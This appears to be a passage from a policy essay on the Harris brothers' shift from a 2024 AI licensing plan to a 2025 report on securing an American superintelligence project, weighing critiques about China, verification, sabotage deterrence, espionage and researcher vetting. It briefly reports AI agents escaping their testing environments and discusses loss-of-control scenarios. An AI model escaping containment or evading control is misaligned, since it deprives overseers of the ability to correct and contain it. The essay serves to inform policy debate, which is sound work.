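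Edouard Harris thought two camps were each ignoring half of this. AI safety advocates start from how hard AI is to control, conclude that everyone must slow down, and play down the evidence that China would cheat. National security officials start from China's record and conclude that America must win the race. They either hope that loss of control isn't a real danger or assume that someone will solve it along the way. Jeremie Harris found it absurd that people treated the two worries as opposites, since China can be a dangerous rival whether or not AI is controllable. He accepted that the two worries start to conflict when someone has to decide what to do.

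This describes the dilemma fairly, but it doesn't explain why the brothers' advice changed. They already feared loss of control in 2024, and their clearest example of a broken treaty, Russia's missile violations, dates from the mid-2000s. If both halves of the problem already existed in 2024, something else must explain why that year's plan ended in a treaty and the 2025 report rules one out for now.

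The brothers also argued that one lab's withdrawal would not stop the race. Edouard Harris said that xAI, Anthropic and perhaps Meta would carry on if Sam Altman decided AI was too dangerous and shut down OpenAI. He thought the shutdown might have more effect if Altman also published frightening results from a new model. Jeremie Harris was more doubtful. He expected gridlock in Congress and a White House worried about China, which by then would have stolen the model.

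The point about OpenAI supports a rule that binds every lab, which the licensing agency would have provided. It counts against relying on licensing only once China is considered. Jeremie Harris made that connection explicitly on The Cognitive Revolution in February 2026, when he said the United States would never manage to regulate AI at home unless it dealt with international competition. He wanted someone to be able to call a halt if a new model could design biological weapons, but said a rival six or twelve months behind would limit how long a halt could last. The 2024 plan had instead started with American rules and left extending them abroad for later.

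### Events between the two reports

The brothers began work on the second report after Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. The essay also helped make the officials they were trying to reach more willing to discuss AGI. Edouard Harris recalled that about a year and a half before the 2025 interview, officials who took AGI seriously often kept quiet because their colleagues didn't take it seriously. By the time of the interview, he said, whole offices discussed it openly, and almost everyone whose work touched on AGI knew the essay.

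In November 2024, the U.S.-China commission called for a "Manhattan Project", which Harris and Harris cite as a sign of growing demand for government involvement. In January 2025, DeepSeek released its R1 model, which matched OpenAI's o1 on many benchmarks. The same month, China announced a 1 trillion yuan investment in AI infrastructure, within days of the announcement of Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre programme.

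At the market rate of about 7.3 yuan to the dollar, 1 trillion yuan is $137 billion. The brothers prefer a rate of 3.64, which reflects what the money can buy inside China, and so value the investment at $275 billion. Their figure makes sense for construction and locally made equipment, but it overstates how many imported chips the money would buy. They wrote that the investment could be a first decisive move towards a national superintelligence programme. It could also be ordinary industrial policy, since both would require many data centres.

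R1 and the investment probably strengthened the brothers' belief that a race was already under way, but they came too late to have started the change. By then the brothers had been working on the new report for months and had already toured the data centre with the special forces operators.

### Belief, politics or a different question

Neither brother seems to have explained in public why the licensing agency is missing from the 2025 report, so this explanation is pieced together from their interviews. The simplest explanation is that they were working on a different question. The State Department commissioned the first investigation to assess the risks of advanced AI, and the brothers proposed safeguards in response. The 2025 report covers what a superintelligence project would need if America decided to have one, which gave them little reason to discuss a licensing agency. Jeremie Harris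 said they had deliberately avoided working out which legal powers the government would use.

Readers have disagreed about what the new question implies, and Edouard Harris called the report "a bit of a Rorschach test". Some people asked the brothers why they were promoting a superintelligence project, while their interviewer, Nathan Labenz, took the report as a warning against one. But the change of question can't account for everything, because the brothers also held policy views that applied with or without a project. They wanted to delay China, and they rejected a deal with Beijing that they couldn't trust.

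Political judgment may have played a part, since Donald Trump won the presidency while the brothers were working on the report. Jeremie Harris described the new administration as people who value a culture of building more than one of regulation. He said AI policy advocates had put such people off by being so cautious, and that anybody could have seen this kind of Republican administration coming. The complaint is odd because his own plan had proposed, eight months before the election, criminal liability for developers and a possible moratorium. Advisers who wanted the new White House to listen would have had good reason to leave those proposals out. But the brothers have not said that this was their reason, and their argument about China would also be a reason to leave them out.

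The best evidence for a change of belief is the February 2026 interview on The Cognitive Revolution. Labenz asked what people absorbed in AI tend to overlook, and Jeremie Harris described what he had overlooked about two years earlier, around the time of the State Department report. He had paid too little attention to infrastructure, including how a lab leases land and why construction runs late, and by 2026 he thought infrastructure was at least half of the problem. He had also not understood how security against a hostile state works in practice, which is hard to learn because agencies keep their methods secret even from one another.

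This explanation fits the 2025 report closely and shows why security became central. It doesn't explain why the report leaves out the licensing agency, since a government could both secure the labs and license them.

Shorter timelines may also explain the change. Harris and colleagues designed their permanent legal regime for use four or more years later, in 2028 or beyond. In April 2025, on episode *#2311* of The Joe Rogan Experience, the brothers said that some lab staff found human-level AI plausible by 2027 or 2028. They cited tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in which the best systems succeeded half the time at AI research tasks that take a person an hour. The length of task that systems could complete at that success rate was doubling about every four months. Going from one hour to a working month of roughly 170 hours takes between seven and eight doublings,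 so the trend would reach month-long tasks in late 2027.

On those dates, the regulator would have arrived at about the same time as the technology it was meant to regulate. The brothers did not make this argument, and their estimates of when the technology will arrive have moved both earlier and later. Jeremie Harris said that when GPT-3 came out in 2020, he expected it to take only two more years, because he didn't understand how much infrastructure AI would need. In 2026 he found both 2027 and 2030 believable, and 2035 a little late.

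By then, verification was not his only doubt about treaties. He argued that states give up weapons only when keeping them brings little advantage, as when nuclear powers cut their arsenals but kept enough to destroy the planet several times over. He wanted the United States to have offensive options, such as the ability to turn off Beijing's electricity in response to an attack on the American grid, and then turn it back on. He said he was not calling for war, only for having the options ready. But his theory of treaties leaves more room for an agreement than he allowed. If Edouard Harris is right that an uncontrollable superintelligence gives its owner little advantage, it is the kind of weapon states have been willing to give up.

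## What critics dispute about the 2025 position

Few people have reviewed the 2025 report in detail, and hardly anyone seems to have criticised the brothers for changing their approach. The fullest direct response came from Nathan Labenz, who interviewed them on The Cognitive Revolution. Most other relevant criticism is about national superintelligence projects or racing in general, and some of it predates the report.

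Opponents of regulation seem to have said little about the 2025 report. The licences and possible moratorium in the 2024 plan were obvious things for them to oppose, but the 2025 report proposes neither for private labs. Some would still object to its export controls and its security rules for data centres. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a hands-off camp that wants no requirements on AI companies and would let them sell chips to anyone who can pay. This camp argues that export controls would concentrate power. Hendrycks and colleagues don't consider its position credible.

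### Whether China would keep an agreement

Labenz read the report as a warning that a national project would require America to fix a huge number of weaknesses, compromise some of its core values to do so, and then trust a few people with enormous power. This turned him against the idea. He preferred to try to rebuild trust with China, even if that was unlikely to work, because he thought Americans had far more in common with the Chinese than with AI systems. He admitted that this might be naive, but he saw no low-risk plan and would rather bet on finding common ground with other humans than on steering a hastily built superintelligence.

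Near the end of the interview, Labenz asked what would have to be in place before a "grand bargain" with China. Jeremie Harris described a sealed enclosure for AI chips that would prevent tampering or at least reveal it to inspectors, with an extra chip inside to check what goes in and comes out. He liked this research but thought it would take too long, because chips are slow to design, manufacture and debug. Until it succeeds, he said, the United States should treat China as an intelligent and committed adversary. Labenz had also asked about exercises that might build trust, and neither brother suggested any.

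The brothers' pessimism about timing has held up so far. In September 2026 the think tank RAND published a strategy for the transition to superintelligence that still lists technology for verifying agreements among the things the United States needs to build (summarised in Clark, 2026, *Import AI 473*). But RAND leaves open whether countries can cooperate to restrain AI, whereas the Harrises rule out a deal under present conditions.

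Tamper-proof chips may not be the only way to verify that a rival is following the rules. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest AI inspectors that would examine a site's code and report only whether it complied, though they call this idea speculative. A treaty could also use two measures they propose to stop chip smuggling: cameras that reveal tampering and firmware updates that make chips report their rough location.

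The Harrises' own sources all agreed that nobody could hide the power demand of a superintelligence data centre. If that is also true in China, the United States could already check, at least roughly, compliance with a limit on the number of giant sites. It could not check what the computers inside were doing, and Jeremie Harris described American intelligence on this as terrible. Better algorithms make verification harder because they let a smaller, less visible site do more.

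The two governments have since started talking. During Trump's visit to China in May 2026, they agreed to start an AI dialogue, which was set to end a two-year freeze in direct talks on AI safety (*China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*). In September they announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The name is less ambitious than it sounds, because the two leaders had simply agreed to call AI "super intelligence" (CBS News, 2026, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). They also agreed on a channel for AI incidents (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

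A dialogue and an incident channel need little verification because they don't limit what either country may build. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) want the talks to stay that modest. They favour having the two countries exchange technical practices on problems such as cyberattacks, weapons misuse and unreliable systems, and leaving export controls out of the talks.

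China has its own reasons to take part. A contributor to DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* said Beijing worries that American firms will develop powerful hacking tools and deny them to China while Chinese networks remain exposed. The contributor expected China to keep pushing AI agents because it also sees a chance to overtake its rivals.

These talks are evidence against the view that cooperation is not a serious idea, which the Harrises heard from national security professionals. They don't weaken the argument that a binding limit needs verification. A treaty would also need a willing government in Washington, so distrust of Beijing is not the only obstacle. In November 2026, Trump rejected global AI regulation while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*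 (2026). Xi gave up nothing by making that call, however.

### Whether an American lead makes superintelligence safer

The brothers want a long lead partly so that researchers have time to learn how to control a superintelligence. Labenz objected that the race itself makes loss of control more likely, because people in a hurry take risks.

Hendrycks and colleagues explain how even sensible officials could come to accept a double-digit chance of losing control, if losing to a rival seems just as bad. They contrast this with the Manhattan Project, whose scientists worried that the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, a senior physicist on the project, set the highest acceptable risk at three in a million. The lab researchers who spoke to the Harrises typically put the chance of losing control of a superintelligence at 10% or more, over 30,000 times Compton's limit.

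An example with invented numbers illustrates the dispute. Suppose a careful American project has a 20% chance of losing control of its superintelligence, while a hurried American project or any Chinese project has a 40% chance. America has a 50% chance of finishing first if it is careful, and it can raise that to 80% either by hurrying or by delaying China.

| Outcome | America is careful | America hurries | America is careful and delays China |
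|---|---|---|---|
| The winner loses control | 30% | 40% | 24% |
| America controls a superintelligence | 40% | 48% | 64% |
| China controls a superintelligence | 30% | 12% | 12% |

Hurrying makes a Chinese victory less likely but loss of control more likely, so whether to hurry depends on which outcome someone fears more. Delaying China does better than either hurrying or not hurrying, which is the best argument for the Harrises' strategy. But that result assumes that China doesn't retaliate and that American leaders stay careful while they are ahead.

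Harris and Harris partly concede the point about care. While arguing for a long lead, they write that if America gets very close to superintelligence before it has the tools to control it, pushing forward "could create more problems than it solves." The exception is large because they also think those tools depend on major breakthroughs. If the breakthroughs don't come, a lead makes America safer only if someone decides to stop pushing forward.

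The final stretch could also be very short, since the labs plan to automate AI research. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher that works 100 times faster than a human. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, AI would make ten years' worth of advances in one. A six-month lead would then have to cover five years' worth. AI might also speed up control research, but the Harrises describe this only as a hope of the labs. Hendrycks and colleagues think an all-out attempt to automate AI research would probably end in loss of control, even with the best existing safeguards.

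Events in 2026 give little reason to expect restraint. Stan (2026) reports in *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* that the Federal Trade Commission opened an investigation into OpenAI, Anthropic and the evaluator METR over AI agents that had escaped their testing environments. Several leading companies signed a one-page safety accord with Trump, with no penalties or timeline. The new Super Intelligence Force had no statutory authority or budget. Anthropic co-founder Clark wrote that American strategy was mostly acceleration, like spending everything on a car's engine and nothing on its seatbelts.

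This supports the critics' worry about haste. It also fits the Harrises' view that a frightening result from one lab would not be enough to stop the race. It doesn't show how a national project with their safeguards would behave, because nobody has set one up.

Other critics want everyone to slow down. In July 2026 the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, called for delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). This is a general argument against racing rather than a reply to the Harrises, but any such plan has to address their question of what happens if China doesn't slow down.

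### Whether sabotage would deter or provoke

Hendrycks and colleagues published their paper in March 2025, a month before the Harrises' report. They argued against the U.S.-China commission's proposal for a Manhattan Project, an idea that appealed to some people in the administration. Also in March, Energy Secretary Chris Wright called the AI race the "new Manhattan Project", according to Semafor's *Tech leaders warn against 'Manhattan Project' race for AI superintelligence* (2025).

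The critics' main objection is that China would not wait for America to win. They picture a desert compound that satellites can easily spot and missiles can easily hit, with many Chinese nationals among its researchers. China would be in danger along with everyone else if the project lost control of its superintelligence, and at America's mercy if it kept control. Either way, Beijing would have a reason to attack before the project finished.

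*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes an alternative called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a standoff in which the threat of sabotage keeps every power from bidding for dominance. A state would start by spying on a rival and then covertly corrupt its training runs. If that failed, the state could escalate to open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply, then physically attack the data centre itself, and finally threaten targets unrelated to AI.

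To keep the standoff stable, states would say in advance how they might respond and build data centres far from cities. They would also allow inspections, so that nobody attacked an ordinary AI service by mistake. Hendrycks and colleagues want the standoff to give states time and a reason to develop verification, and don't expect it to last for decades.

The Harrises agree with part of this. Edouard Harris praised the paper for recognising that states would need to disrupt their rivals' projects. But the standoff requires security that keeps criminals and terrorists away from AI models while leaving each project vulnerable to other states. Intelligence specialists told him that nobody could set security that precisely, because groups that work for a state have almost all of that state's tools.

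The two sides disagree more sharply about whether America should protect its data centres from attack. The Cold War superpowers limited missile defences by treaty in 1972 because they had come to see that such defences could upset the balance that kept either side from striking first. Hendrycks and colleagues want similar understandings against fortifying data centres. The Harrises want to fortify America's data centres while disrupting China's AI projects. Beijing would probably see that as an attempt to escape the standoff and win.

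The Harrises reply that the risk of escalation already exists, because China would respond to any American lab that came close to superintelligence. On The Cognitive Revolution, Jeremie Harris added that American restraint is also dangerous. He said that Washington had let China get away with hostile acts, such as running police stations on American soil, for fear of escalation, and that this had taught China to go further. Edouard Harris compared great powers to gangs in Chicago, which can't stop each other's attacks and rely on the threat of revenge, though such gangs do still kill each other.

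*Against racing to AGI* (2025), a paper that favours cooperation and deterrence over a race, argues that deterrence would become dangerously unstable if AI projects were very resistant to cyberattacks and other sabotage, because it would then depend entirely on the threat of missile strikes. The Harrises also expect good security to force attackers into more visible methods, but they think this would deter attackers. It might not deter a government that expects the loser of the race to be helpless, because that government might accept retaliation as the smaller risk.

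There is little direct evidence on either side. Iran's drone strikes on Amazon data centres, which Brookings described, show that a state at odds with America will hit such buildings, but not how a nuclear power would respond to an attack on its most important one. RAND's strategy, in Clark's summary, leaves open whether any country can suppress a rival's AI programme. One option it describes is for the United States to stop its own frontier development above certain thresholds while preventing others from going further. China would have more reason to tolerate that than the Harrises' plan, under which America disrupts Chinese projects and continues its own.

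### How good the evidence of espionage is

The brothers' claim that China has almost certainly penetrated every frontier lab rests largely on unnamed sources. Zvi Mowshowitz complained that readers couldn't tell how typical the worried insiders in the 2024 interviews were, and that complaint applies here too.

The public cases are easier to check. Harris and Harris mention that Chinese state-backed hackers obtained a Microsoft cryptographic key that gave them access to sensitive data on the company's cloud servers. Chinese hackers also got into major American broadband providers. These cases show that China can break into large technology companies, but neither involved the theft of a frontier model. The brothers told Perrigo about a case closer to model theft, in which attackers stole intellectual property from a top American technology company's AI data centre. The published account names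 neither the company nor the attackers.

In *US AI Datacenters Face Chinese Espionage and Sabotage Risks* (2025), an OECD monitor that tracks AI incidents labelled the press coverage of the report as describing a hazard, meaning a credible future harm. The label is weak evidence of whether theft has already happened, because the monitor classified news articles and did not investigate labs.

Other organisations share the general concern. Recorded Future (2025), a threat intelligence company, judged it almost certain that China would keep using economic espionage to advance its AI. ARI (2026), a US advocacy group, warned that malicious code could spread through AI infrastructure while everything seemed to work normally, and said no company could defend against this alone. These assessments support better security but don't establish that China is already inside every lab.

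The Harrises' claim is also hard to disprove. Jeremie Harris recalled a conversation in which someone at OpenAI took the lack of comparable Chinese models as evidence that China had not stolen anything. He thought this was foolish, because China would not have to release a model built with stolen secrets. He is right about that, but it means critics can't use the performance of China's public models as evidence against the claim.

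Strong Chinese models don't prove theft either, since China's researchers may simply be very good. The Harrises themselves provide some evidence for this, writing that DeepSeek made its V3 model more than ten times as efficient with three fairly simple techniques, which it then published. Edouard Harris suspected DeepSeek had few close ties to the Chinese state before the end of 2024, because its founder had openly complained that American chip controls were hurting the company.

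How Chinese labs keep up with American ones matters because the Harrises expect better security to create a real lead. Securing American labs should slow Chinese labs down if theft explains how they keep up. But if Chinese researchers mostly manage on their own, security would protect whatever lead America has without adding much to it.

### Researchers with ties to China

Labenz's concern about American values applies especially to the Harrises' proposals for staff. The brothers say Chinese intelligence selects its targets by ethnicity as well as nationality. To illustrate the pressure it applies, they cite a former official's account of a power cut at a student dormitory at Berkeley. The official said the Chinese students panicked because they had to check in regularly and feared that a parent might lose access to insulin if they didn't.

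Jeremie Harris called this coercion a tragedy and said Chinese people were its main victims. He cited the internment of Japanese people during the Second World War as an example of where such arguments can lead, but still thought someone had to describe the problem openly.

Civil-liberties groups don't seem to have responded to the report in public, but they would likely object that screening by ancestry punishes people for what a foreign government might do to them. The Harrises describe pressure applied through relatives, money and property in China. That supports a narrower approach, in which a project asks every applicant about those ties, whatever their background. Some of the vetting they propose does this, with detailed questions about family locations and travel. But their emphasis on ethnicity could easily encourage an agency to use ancestry as a shortcut.

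The evidence about researchers is also weaker than the evidence about hacking. The Berkeley story comes from one former official, and Edouard Harris said the students were not working in particularly sensitive areas. The story shows how closely China can monitor its citizens abroad, not that they pass on AI secrets. The brothers don't estimate how many lab employees have passed on such secrets.

Harsh screening could also help China directly. George Washington University covered a report that found a "massive uptick" in the Chinese government's recruitment of AI scientists in the United States. Hendrycks and colleagues want to make it easier for AI scientists to immigrate, and the Harrises want a faster way to clear foreign researchers. If vetting instead drove those researchers out of American labs, they would be easier for China to recruit.
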